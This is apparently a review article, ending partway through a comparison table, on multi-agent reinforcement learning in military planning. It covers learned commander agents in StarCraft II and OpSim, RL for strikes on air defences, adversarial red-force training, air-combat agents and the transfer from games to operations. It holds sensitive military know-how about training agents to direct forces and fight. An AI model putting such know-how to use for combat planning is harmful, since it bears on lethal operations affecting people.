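# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in military planning: the risks of relying on learned policies

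## Learned policies and military plans: the basic ideas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several software agents to act in the same environment by trial and error. Programmers build a simulation and choose a number to represent success. The agents then play the simulation repeatedly, sometimes millions of times, while an algorithm adjusts them to increase that number. The agents learn their behaviour through this process, so programmers do not write it out. The single-agent version, reinforcement learning (RL), is older and works the same way.

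The method became famous through games, when AlphaStar learned StarCraft II and OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, both to the level of experienced human players. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) connect those results with a surge of military research that treats such games as digital wargames. The U.S. Army's research laboratory had a further reason for interest. In *Survey of Recent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Utilizing Centralized Training*, Sharma, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) argue that command and control (the direction of forces by a commander, and the people and systems that carry it out) becomes exponentially harder as the number of robots, programs and soldiers grows. They also expect future battlefields to supply too little recorded data for ordinary machine learning. MARL agents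 generate their own data by acting, in practice nearly always in a simulation.

### A river crossing

Three uncrewed ground vehicles have to cross a river with two fords. An enemy is somewhere on the far bank, and the radio link sometimes fails.

In RL, the program that controls each vehicle is called an *agent*. Its *observation* is the data it receives from its own cameras, position receiver and radio. An *action* is something it can do next, such as drive a few metres north, halt, fire or transmit. After each step the simulation gives the agent a *reward*, a number the designers have chosen to represent success, such as +10 for every vehicle that reaches the far bank and −10 for every vehicle lost. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that actions that led to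 high reward become more likely.

Training aims at the total reward over the whole crossing, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discounted return is the current reward, plus the next reward multiplied by $\gamma$, plus the one after that multiplied by $\gamma$ twice, and so on, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Because chance plays a part in any battle, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return, called the *expected* discounted return.

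The discount factor, $\gamma$, determines how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for about 0.003 per cent, so the agent has practically no reason to work towards it. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype planning aid for a squad of about ten soldiers, trained in simulation with a discount factor of 0.99. The reward was +5 for destroying the enemy squad and +0.002 for each decision that brought the friendly squad closer to the enemy. From 1,000 decisions away, the +5 is worth roughly 0.0002, a tenth of the immediate reward for moving one step closer. In the main run the rewards levelled off and the squad never destroyed the enemy. Corbett attributes this to early convergence on mediocre routes. Whether discounting contributed is unknown, but the arithmetic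 shows that a setting soldiers are unlikely to ask about can make a small immediate reward outweigh the reward for completing the mission.

### The formal model

For a single agent with a complete view of the scene, the standard model is the Markov decision process. Three vehicles with partial views need a larger one, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes it as a list of nine items:

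- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, here the three vehicles.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states: every way the whole scene could truly be, including enemy positions that no vehicle can detect. A probability distribution $b_0$ governs where things start.
- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to vehicle $i$. One choice from each vehicle makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that state $s$ turns into state $s'$ when the vehicles take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
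- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations that vehicle $i$ can receive.
- $O(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the vehicles receive the observations $\mathbf{o}$ after the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ has led to state $s'$.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the exercise ends.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

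A solution is a *joint policy* $\pi$, made up of one local policy per vehicle. The local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability that vehicle $i$ takes action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of its own past actions and observations. Memory matters because a tank that drove behind a wood a minute ago is still there. The team's objective, which Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state in the same form, is to maximise

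$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim b_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0\Big]\Big]$$

that is, the discounted return averaged over the possible starting states and over everything that chance does afterwards.

Nobody finds the best joint policy for a problem of realistic size. Even if each vehicle could receive only two different observations, had two possible actions, and acted for ten steps, there would be 1,024 possible observation histories by Amato's way of counting. The number of possible policies for one vehicle would have 309 digits, and the number of joint policies for all three would have 925. Solving the problem exactly is NEXP-complete, which means that the worst cases require essentially doubly exponential effort. Practical methods sample, improve the policies they have, and stop at a good one. Usually nobody knows how far that policy is from the best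 possible one.

### Why several learners are harder to train than one

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) names three difficulties that come with additional learners, and all three occur in the river example.

One problem is that each agent's environment changes as its teammates learn. Early in training, the first vehicle discovers that it can wait at the northern ford and cross safely while the second draws fire. Then the second vehicle learns to stop drawing fire, and waiting no longer makes the crossing safe, even though the river and the enemy are unchanged. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) note in *QMIX* that when agents learn independently, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, loses its guarantee of convergence, even with unlimited exploration. Sharma and colleagues add that stored experience becomes outdated as teammates change,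 and that agents that each have the best policy for themselves can still make a poor team.

Each vehicle also observes only part of the situation. When the far bank looks empty, it may be safe, or a teammate may have just spotted an anti-tank team and sent a warning that the radio dropped. The right action differs between these cases, even though the vehicle observes the same thing.

Another difficulty is assigning credit to individual agents when the team shares a reward. Suppose two vehicles cross while the third sits behind a hill throughout, and the team earns +20. Each agent receives that full reward, so training reinforces sitting behind the hill along with everything else. Sharma and colleagues list such "lazy agents" among the field's known problems. COMA, a method Amato describes, addresses this by holding the other vehicles' actions fixed and comparing the estimated value of what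 one vehicle did with the average over what it might have done. If the third vehicle's choice made no difference, its credit is zero.

### Ways to train a team

The simplest scheme is *independent learning*, in which each vehicle runs its own single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. At the other extreme, one central controller collects every observation and orders every vehicle. This removes much of the coordination problem but scales badly. If each vehicle has four actions, three vehicles have 64 joint actions and ten have more than a million. The controller also needs fast, reliable communication during use, which an enemy with a jammer will try to block.

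Most current work takes a middle course called *centralised training with decentralised execution*. In the simulator, the learning algorithm can use information about the whole battlefield, including hidden enemies. After training, each vehicle acts only on its own history. Amato traces the idea back to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and remarks that nobody seems to have defined it formally. Two algorithms represent the two main families.

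QMIX trains each agent to estimate the value of its available actions, and a "mixing network" combines those estimates into one for the team. Rashid and colleagues designed the mixing network so that a rise in one agent's estimate can never lower the team's. Each agent can therefore pick the action it estimates to be best, and together these choices form the joint action with the highest estimated value for the team. They acknowledge that the method cannot exactly represent situations where one agent's best action depends on what another is doing at the same moment, such as when vehicles must choose between fords that can each hold only one vehicle.

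MAPPO adapts PPO, a single-agent algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Alongside the policy, it trains a second network that estimates how much return to expect. Because this network is needed only during training, it can use information from the whole battlefield. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) compared MAPPO with independent PPO, which has no such central information, on 23 small StarCraft II skirmishes. The two did about equally well on most maps, but MAPPO did better on a few hard ones. With 27 marines against 30, for example, it won 94 per cent of games and independent PPO won 70 per cent. At least in tactical fights inside a game, then, central information during training often makes little difference but sometimes improves results considerably.

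*Self-play* supplies opponents by training the agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponents improve as the agent does, and nobody has to script an enemy. But the agent gets used to opponents that learned in the same simulator.

*Hierarchical policies* split decisions by timescale. A high-level policy picks a task or a manner of fighting, and low-level policies carry it out. At the river, the high-level policy might assign fords and covering fire once a minute while the low-level policies steer. Lockheed Martin used this design for its entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a U.S. defence research contest in simulated F-16 gun duels. According to Pierron and Lahire, a trained selector switched among three trained sub-policies: one aggressive, one conservative, and one for holding a favourable position.

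### From a policy to a course of action

A military staff produces courses of action, which look rather different from policies. A *course of action* is a candidate plan that the staff prepares, tests against enemy responses and offers to a commander. In the U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook*, the staff initiates planning, analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, wargames and compares them, gets one approved, and writes the plan or order. The work is slow, and each step builds on the earlier ones. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that when a staff is unfamiliar with the steps, early errors cause more and more trouble as planning goes on. The time before a battle limits how many courses of action a staff can consider, and Dabholkar and colleagues point out that the staff tests each one against only a small set of enemy plans. The leader of a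 company or smaller unit has little staff help and works through a shorter procedure, often in a few hours.

For the river crossing, a staff might write that vehicle A covers from the hill, B and C cross at the northern ford at first light, and all three switch to the southern ford if mines block the northern one. *Automated Generation of Diverse Courses of Actions for Multi-Agent Operations* (2025) similarly formalises a course of action as a list $C = [\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n]$, where each $\tau_i$ is one agent's sequence of tasks. Its genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate solutions, assigns the tasks, and an RL agent only puts them in order.

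A trained policy need not contain any such list. It holds a response to every observation it might receive, encoded in many thousands of numbers in a network. To get a plan from it, someone has to run it in simulation and record what the vehicles do. The commander can then read how the policy responded to the simulated enemy's actions in those runs, but not what it would do if the enemy acted differently.

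### Tactical, operational, strategic

The 2022 edition of the U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0*, since reissued (Small Wars Journal, 2025), divides warfare into four levels. At the *national strategic* level, the government sets policy goals and uses diplomatic, economic, informational and military means to pursue them. At the *theatre strategic* level, a combatant commander pursues those goals within one region. The *operational* level covers campaigns and major operations, which link the fighting to the strategy. The *tactical* level covers battles, engagements and individual actions. The Army treats the levels as "conceptual, without finite limits or boundaries", and some commanders work at more than one, but planning horizons, methods and products differ greatly from level to level.

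Three vehicles at a ford are near the bottom of the tactical level. Most published MARL work is also tactical, including much of the work described as "strategic". That word has other meanings in this field. In game theory, a strategy is a player's complete rule for acting, and the makers and players of StarCraft II call its genre real-time strategy. *A Data-Driven Discretized CS:GO Simulation Environment to Facilitate Strategic Multi-Agent Planning Research* (Wang, Ustun and McGroarty, 2025) uses a shooter game between small teams. Pierron and Lahire write of "long-term strategic decisions" by the upper layer of a hierarchical controller, but the intended application is a handful of aircraft in one engagement. These uses are legitimate, but they don't refer to the level at which governments or theatre commanders plan. A reader who assumes that "strategic planning" in a title refers to that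 level will be wrong by two or three levels.

### Four uses

Proposals for using multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) in military planning mix together four jobs, which differ in what the software produces and in what must happen before its output has consequences.

The least dangerous use of a learned policy is *playing the enemy in a wargame*. A bad policy spoils the exercise or, worse, teaches officers to beat an enemy unlike any real one. Ustun, who helped develop the shooter-game environment, works on MARL models for synthetic characters, mainly in military training simulations.

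A second job is *recommending plans*, where the software serves as a decision-support system that proposes plans for a person to decide on. Dabholkar and colleagues describe the hope for an artificial "commander's assistant" that generates courses of action for the staff. Corbett's AGAMOTTO recommends plans at squad level, using RL rather than MARL because it has only one learner. It takes terrain, mission and suspected enemy positions from the leader's digital map and trains a policy for that particular mission on a desktop computer, with a six-hour limit. The training runs stayed within the limit, but none of the five variants reached the ratio of enemy killed to friendly survivors that would count as success. Corbett now thinks that pure RL is probably insufficient. The proposed fix, still untested, is to start the learning from the leader's own draft plan.

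*Directing units during execution* means giving orders during the battle. The agent that Dabholkar and colleagues trained does this in simulation, with forces represented down to platoons. In TigerClaw, a scenario about crossing a dry riverbed, a single network gives orders to each group of units in turn. Although the stated motivation for the research is largely to develop a planning assistant, the system being tested acts as a commander.

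The last job is *controlling a single vehicle*, the subject of much air combat research. Of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate, 12 train only one aircraft, and all the combat takes place in simulators. The policies learn real skill at flying and shooting, but a military staff would not call the result a plan.

These jobs differ little technically. The same network that commands units in a simulator can be used to recommend a plan, if somebody takes the simulated run as the plan, or to direct a battle, if somebody sends its orders to real units. This is a reason to ask which job the researchers tested for each result, rather than which job they had in mind.

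### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

Teams of language-model agents, a newer kind of system, are also called "multi-agent" and are easily confused with MARL. A language model is a network trained to produce text. A team consists of several such models, or several copies of one, with different written instructions, such as to act as the planner, the critic or the enemy. The agents coordinate by reading one another's messages. Developers do use RL to train language models, but typically to reward good answers or finished computer tasks. Joint learning defines MARL, and the members of a language-model team have not usually learned to fight alongside each other over millions of simulated battles.

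Titles do not help much in distinguishing MARL from other multi-agent methods. *IFPV* (2026) offers an "integrated multi-agent framework" for operational planning and cites AutoGen and ReAct, two frameworks for language-model agents. *UC-PSRO* (2026) also aims to generate courses of action, for swarms facing an adversary, but takes a MARL approach. It is based on policy-space response oracles, a method that builds up a set of policies by repeatedly training a new one to do well against a mixture of the existing ones. Vidra (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, uses a "multi-agent council" in which five proposers draft plans for the friendly side, a red team judges them, and the proposers revise them in response. Over 50 synthetic scenarios, a simpler planner won 92 per cent of its wargames, and 82 per cent once the enemy could pick the best of eight sampled replies. The council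 also scored 82 per cent. Because the council works by criticising and rewriting drafts, these results are not evidence about policies that learn from reward.

The distinction between MARL policies and large language models matters most higher up the chain of command. Thunderforge, a U.S. defence project for theatre-level planning, relies on large language models, according to Corbett. A team of language models can produce written reasons for its choices, whether or not they are sound, while a MARL policy usually outputs only the action. The team will also make different mistakes, so a failure rate measured on trained policies in a simulated skirmish cannot be assumed to apply to it.

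## What these agents have been built to do

In its 2020 fiscal year the U.S. Army's research laboratory began training what it called an "artificial commander". Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, describe earlier planning tools, several of which they had worked on. In the late 1990s a programme at DARPA, the U.S. defence research agency, continually re-optimised the routes of aircraft in an air battle. An Army project from the same period turned a rough battle sketch into a detailed timetable, and in the early 2000s another DARPA project used game-solving algorithms to anticipate enemy plans. These tools tended to work well once someone had described the problem precisely, but whenever a new weapon or tactic appeared, specialists had to revise the description by hand, which was slow and expensive. The laboratory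 wanted to overcome this decades-old limitation with an RL agent, which could in principle learn to handle the change by playing through it.

### Commanding a task force

The laboratory's test case was TigerClaw, a scenario that military experts wrote at the Army's captains' course at Fort Benning, Georgia. In it, a task force of tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and aviation has to cross a dry riverbed that has only two crossing points, destroy the defenders and open the way for the division's main attack.

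RL needs a simulator that runs much faster than real time and in many copies at once, and the researchers could not find a military one that met all their requirements. So they rebuilt the scenario in the StarCraft II map editor. The game's siege tanks stand in for armour, its marines for infantry and its "Banshee" aircraft for aviation, all redrawn as standard military symbols. The researchers took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the scenario's operations order. They estimated damage and endurance, choosing values to keep the fight balanced, and gave most units only one weapon. RL removed the need to write tactics by hand, but people still had to build the models the agents trained on. Adding a new weapon still means creating a new unit in the editor and estimating how much damage it does.

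The agent that Dabholkar and colleagues trained in 2023, mainly to attack it, shows how narrow the commander's job is. The simulation represents both sides down to platoons, but the agent can command them only as part of five control groups: tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and aviation. The network receives an image of the map showing both sides' units, plus a list of 287 numbers such as unit health. For each group in turn, it can either do nothing or order an attack on the centre of one of nine map regions. If it orders an attack, the whole group moves there and fires at any enemy that comes within range on the way.

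That makes ten distinct orders per group, and 100,000 combinations for the five groups together. This set is deliberately tiny by StarCraft standards because a smaller one is easier to learn, but it rules out many ordinary tactics. The agent can't send half its tanks to each crossing or move a group past an enemy position without opening fire.

The laboratory also put TigerClaw into OpSim, a military decision-support tool that connects to command software the Army already uses. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) report both sets of early results in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*. All three versions below ran entirely in simulation, at the tactical level.

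| | StarCraft II, 2021 | OpSim, 2021 | StarCraft II, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Narayanan and colleagues | Goecks and colleagues | Dabholkar and colleagues |
| Orders available | Six, including move, attack and patrol, aimed at points on the map | Twelve, such as turn towards the goal, halt, fire and call for fire | Two, aimed at nine regions |
| Training | 8,000 battles against a bot with hand-written rules | 212,000 battles in 44 hours | About 134,000 battles with PPO, or 376,000 with an older algorithm, A3C, against a scripted defender |
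| Yardstick | One human player, ten battles | A rule-based commander that military experts wrote from doctrine | The same agent under attack |
| Result over 100 battles | Slightly higher score than the human, with fewer friendly losses | Friendly losses down from about 4 units to 0.4; enemy losses up from 5.4 to 8.4 | High scores with PPO, markedly lower ones with A3C |

Goecks and colleagues conclude that such agents can outperform "significantly both human and doctrine-based baselines", but their results support only the claim about doctrine-based baselines well. In the StarCraft comparison, the paper describes the agent's performance as comparable to the human's and slightly better, and the human baseline was one player over ten games. In OpSim, the agent outperformed the baseline by a large margin, and its tactics made military sense. It fought with its tank and infantry companies, its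 most lethal units, and kept vulnerable units out of contact. But that baseline was a rule engine supplied with the software, and nobody compared the agent with a staff that had time to plan.

The amount of training behind the StarCraft result is also unclear. Goecks and colleagues write that their agents needed more than 40 million training steps to produce satisfactory results. At their stated speed of 8 million steps, or 12,800 battles, a day, 40 million steps would take 64,000 battles, which is hard to reconcile with the 8,000 reported for the trained models. More battles also don't guarantee a better commander. The A3C agent of 2023 trained on nearly three times as many as the PPO agent but scored far lower on TigerClaw.

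Dabholkar and colleagues also trained a commander for a second map, based on the Army's National Training Center in California, where the friendly force has to defend Fort Irwin against an attacker scripted to seek it out. They did this partly to find out whether the agent would adopt a defensive strategy. Instead, it went out and hunted down the attackers, which worked in the game.

Both 2021 publications call TigerClaw "brigade-scale", although the friendly side is a single task force, roughly the size of a battalion. The commander is a single learner, and the 20 parallel "actor-learners" in the first StarCraft experiment are copies of it that play separate battles to gather experience faster.

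### Planning strikes on air defences

RAND, a U.S. policy research organisation, tried using RL to get strike aircraft past surface-to-air missiles. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) connected standard learning algorithms to AFSIM, a combat simulation that the U.S. Department of Defense uses widely, and applied them to highly simplified versions of the mission. The aircraft learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effect of a jammer or decoy on a missile site, as a human planner would have them do.

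RAND's team found that plain reinforcement learning was inefficient and prone to "learning collapse", where an agent loses skill it had already gained. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) helped by limiting how much the policy changed at each update. Simulation was the only realistic source of experience, because agents also need to learn from failures, and few real missions have faced air defences and virtually all of those succeeded.

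Zhang and colleagues could not tell how the computing power and time required would grow as missions approached the size of a realistic raid, which involves dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites. They expected a trained agent to cope fairly easily when the number or position of the assets changes. That would matter a great deal to a planner who has hours rather than weeks, but in 2020 it was still an expectation about prototypes on toy missions.

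RL also competes with operations research, the mathematics of optimisation, which analysts have used to plan routes for decades. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* compares the two approaches for a package of aircraft penetrating enemy airspace, and attributes the interest in RL partly to the relatively simple simulated environment. The older methods are also strong in simple environments, so beating an untrained agent or one person's plan doesn't show that a staff should prefer RL to the optimiser it may already have.

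Agents have also been trained to command air defences. Goecks and colleagues describe work by Sun and others, who trained one in a simulation built on the Unreal game engine. It won more often than human experts did, both when the attackers flew fixed routes and formations and when these varied at random. In both cases, the attackers followed preset patterns and did not learn how to get past the defence.

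### Playing the enemy

An opponent that exploits every weakness in a plan is useful in a wargame, and this is the idea behind Red Force Response. The British consultancy Frazer-Nash built the software for a command-and-control project of the UK's defence science laboratory. A planner enters a course of action for the friendly side, Blue, and the software trains a Red force to beat it. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues tested it in simulation on two invented tactical scenarios.

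In one of them, eight Blue armoured units advance on two bridges, protected by six missile systems and four fighters. Red has twelve aircraft: four fighters, three strike aircraft, four for suppressing air defences and one for electronic warfare. It also has some ground forces, a frigate, and a satellite with its ground station. The battle lasts one simulated hour, divided into ten-second steps. At each step a Red unit can move two kilometres north, south, east or west, or use its weapon. To win, Red has to stop the armour before it captures the bridges.

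After 17,587 training episodes, Red won 91 per cent of 200 test battles. A plan written by a human user won 27 per cent. Training and testing together took about 16 hours on a single rented cloud machine. If every new plan needed its own training run, that would be short enough for some kinds of staff work.

Frazer-Nash's team then used replays and maps of where the aircraft had spent their time to work out how Red was winning. Its fighters concentrated in the south-west, where they shot down the Blue strike aircraft sent to destroy the satellite ground station. Red had learned that campaigns went better when the satellite kept reporting. The aircraft that suppress air defences waited at the edge of missile range until they could all attack at once. A Blue planner could use both findings, though Chance and colleagues add that a real Red commander might not accept the risks the agent took.

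The other scenario ran in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame that several armed forces use. Red defends a stretch of coast with six F-35C fighters, a frigate and four howitzers against a Blue frigate and 44 tanks. The software is more detailed and much slower, with training running at 85 steps a second, compared with 735 in the simpler simulation. The whole run of 10.8 million steps amounts to about a thousand full-length battles. Red won 85 per cent of 500 tests.

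Red reached that figure using "curiosity". A second network predicts what will happen next in the game, and the agent gets a small bonus whenever the prediction is wrong, so it keeps trying things it hasn't tried before. With curiosity alone, Red improved quickly but did not keep its gains. With only the ordinary rewards for attacking and winning, it learned slowly. The combination beat both, by 14 and 18 percentage points.

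Blue follows a fixed course of action on the coast, whatever Red does. That suits a tool meant to find weaknesses in one particular plan, and a score of 85 or 91 per cent is useful evidence that the plan has them. It does not show how Red would fare against a Blue commander who noticed the fighters massing in the south-west and responded. The 27 per cent is also limited evidence, because it is the score of one human plan and not of the best that a staff could write.

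Black and Darken, at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, are more ambitious. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024), they aim to build an agent that plays large wargames better than people do and can then advise planners. Their simulator, Atlatl, is a deliberately simple turn-based board game, played on hexagons, that scores kills, losses and the holding of towns. Darken had already used RL for small engagements of this kind. According to Goecks and colleagues, Boron and Darken found that changing the discount factor changed which principles of war the agents followed, such as massing force. A planner who wanted cautious behaviour could easily get aggressive behaviour by accident, or the reverse.

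Black and Darken's design for large battles has three layers. A "commander" uses a coarse summary of the board, which adds up what lies in each block of hexagons, to set subgoals. "Managers" break these down further, and an "operator" moves each unit. The operator uses a seven-by-seven grid centred on its own unit. Everything beyond the grid is compressed into its outer ring and counts for less the farther away it is. Because these views always have the same dimensions, an agent trained on a small board can also play on a big one.

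The published test of these views is small. On a ten-by-ten board with one town and two to four units a side, the researchers trained agents for 2 million steps from a single starting position and played 1,000 games. A scripted agent averaged about 814 points. A learned agent that could see the whole board averaged about 1,096, and one with the local view scored only slightly lower, at about 1,071. When the researchers switched to random starting positions and 5 million steps, the local agents learned much faster than the one with the full view, but they had not yet played the scripted agent from those positions.

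A bigger improvement came from having the agent choose among several policies, some learned and some scripted. For each policy, a separate network predicts the final score if that policy played the rest of the game, and the agent uses the policy with the best prediction for its next move. This improved on the best single policy by 62.6 per cent. Adding more policies helped even when the new ones were worse on average, presumably because each was good at something. The predictions assume that the enemy plays in a particular way, though, and it isn't obvious how well the agent would choose against an opponent who plays differently.

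The full three-layer hierarchy was still untrained when the paper came out. The researchers planned to train one layer at a time from the bottom up, keeping the others frozen, to avoid the moving-target problem that arises when several policies learn at once. In 2024 they wrote that no AI agent had been shown to outperform people generally at wargaming.

### Teams of aircraft

Hierarchical methods have made more progress in air combat, where there are few units and each engagement is short. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between pilot agents and a commander agent. The researchers, from a Swiss AI institute and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, present the system as a low-cost way to explore courses of action in preset scenarios.

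There are two types of aircraft. One is fast, agile and armed with rockets as well as a cannon; the other is slower and has only a cannon, but with a longer range. For each type the team trains a policy for fighting and another for escaping, and every aircraft of the same type shares them. The fighting policies go through five levels of opponents:

1. targets that stay in one place;
2. targets that move and fire at random;
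3. scripted opponents that chase the nearest aircraft;
4. the policy learned at level three;
5. a mixture of the policies from all earlier levels.

Then the team freezes the pilot policies and trains the commander. The software calls the commander separately for each aircraft, and it chooses whether to escape, attack the nearest opponent or attack the second nearest. The matching pilot policy flies the aircraft until something important happens, such as a loss, or until ten simulation steps have passed, which is typically one second. Selmonaj and colleagues call these commands strategic, but making such choices every second or so is at most a flight leader's job.

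In 1,000 simulated battles of three against three, the team with the commander won 63.7 per cent, lost 16.2 per cent and drew 20.1 per cent. Its opponents had equal weapons and also switched between fighting and escaping, but they did so at random, with fighting three times as likely as escaping. The result is therefore a fairly clean measure of how much good choices add when both sides can already fly. It doesn't measure how the team would do against human pilots or another trained commander.

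In one variation, the commander could only choose between fight and flight, with the nearest opponent as the automatic target, and wins fell to 53.5 per cent. In another, it could see and select all three opponents instead of the nearest two, and wins fell to 48.2 per cent, probably because the larger choice was harder to learn. A single commander that received every aircraft's observations and directed the whole team at once won about 60 per cent at best, so letting each aircraft decide from its own surroundings did not reduce wins here.

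The team also compared the two-level design with a single ordinary policy that had to learn both fighting and escaping. That policy never performed as well as the fighting policy had halfway through its own training. But the team trained the single policy directly against the scripted opponents, without the five-level course, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the hierarchy from the benefit of the course.

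Without further training, the commander still won more than half of its battles in teams of two to five. When outnumbered two against four or three against five, it won, lost and drew about equally often. Battles of ten or fifteen a side mostly ended in draws, even with twice the time. Pilots ordered to fight also sometimes fled, even when their side clearly outnumbered the enemy.

All of this happens in two dimensions, with the aircraft at a constant altitude. The physics covers only speed and direction, and the setting is close combat in which the enemy's position is known. The researchers were building a three-dimensional version when they published. American work on teams is also still done largely in simulation. Li and Castor (2026), for example, study two-against-two intercepts that autonomous agents flew in support of DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, and train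 other models to predict who will win and where the agents will make tactical errors.

### Flying one aircraft

The best-known result in military RL involves a single aircraft on each side. In DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, agents from eight companies fought one another in simulated F-16s. The winner then beat an experienced U.S. Air Force pilot 5–0. The pilot, a graduate of the service's Weapons Instructor Course, flew in a virtual-reality simulator. Goecks and colleagues name Heron Systems as the winning company. Pierron and Lahire's survey names Lockheed Martin, but Lockheed was the runner-up.

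The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation, supplied practice opponents and evaluated the entries. Its account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), concludes that AI agents could surpass human experts. The agent clearly did so in this contest, but five duels with one pilot are a small sample, and the pilot fought through a headset in the environment where the agent had been trained. Precise manoeuvring at close range is also the part of air combat that suits a computer best. Goecks and colleagues suggest that agents take over low-level control of the aircraft while pilots manage the wider fight.

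The simulator trials were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which planned from the start to move the algorithms to small drones and finally to full-sized aircraft. By 2024, the contest between AI and human pilots looked closer. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, who had just flown in an F-16 under AI control, said the AI was roughly an even match for a pilot with more than 2,000 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *artificial intelligence dogfight* coverage.

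In Sweden, the aircraft maker Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025 with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. A pilot was on board throughout. Centaur took control for manoeuvres in combat beyond visual range, where opponents rely on sensors and long-range missiles, and on the third flight the other aircraft was a real Gripen D. The trials tested one agent in one aircraft, so they provide evidence about flying but not about coordination or planning. According to some reports, Centaur issued the command to fire, but Saab described it in its announcement as cueing the pilot, which leaves the decision to shoot with a person.

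## Whether skill learned in simulation carries over to operations

Apart from a few flights in real aircraft, such as Saab's Gripen E trials, nearly all the results so far come from simulators. The case for expecting such skill to be useful in war usually starts from games:

1. RL has beaten experts at complex strategy games.
2. Military planning resembles those games in the ways that matter.
3. So RL can plan well in war.

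In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) ask, for the U.S. Department of Defense, whether systems that can beat world experts at games could also outperform people in defence applications. The Army Research Laboratory also developed its artificial commander because it expected the speed and complexity of a war against a near-equal enemy to often require decisions faster than people can make them.

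### What the game results establish

RL's record against human experts has become stronger. In Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its 40 pieces, the pieces have more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, and for years the best people beat the best programs. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained an agent called Ataraxos by self-play for a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses between games, while the agent could not adapt to its opponent.

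Generals.io is a browser game in which players spread armies across a grid and see only the squares next to their own. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent had no human games to copy, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

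Such agents can find new strategies as well as play known ones more accurately. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases of AI systems finding strategies with no human precedent, including the poker program Libratus, which beat champions with oversized bets that top players were not making at the time. This matters for planning because a planner that could only repeat old plans would be of little use against an enemy who had studied them.

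However, neither Stratego nor Generals.io simulates combat in any detail, so the gap in wargaming skill between AI agents and people that Black and Darken noted in 2024 may remain.

### How far planning resembles a game

The argument that skill learned in simulation carries over to operations is weakest in its claim that the two are alike. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) tested that claim for the U.S. Air Force in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*. They rated ten games and AI test environments and ten real command processes from 0 to 4 on each of ten features that make a problem hard. They interviewed serving officers about the command processes. The median game had 2.5 of the ten features, and the median command process had nine.

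The choice of games explains part of this difference, since the ten include tic-tac-toe, Tetris and balancing a pole on a cart. But even bridge, the game with the most hard features, has only six, while the command process with the fewest, locating and identifying missing personnel, has eight.

It is more informative to compare StarCraft II, the Army's chosen test bed, with the Military Decision Making Process, the staff procedure through which the Army develops courses of action. Walsh and colleagues rated them as follows, with higher numbers meaning harder:

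| Feature | StarCraft II | Army staff planning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which decisions are due | 4 | 1 |
| Size of the problem | 2 | 2 |
| Interlocking sub-problems | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden information | 2 | 2 |
| Change in rules and surroundings | 0 | 3 |
| Shortage of data and simulators | 0 | 3 |
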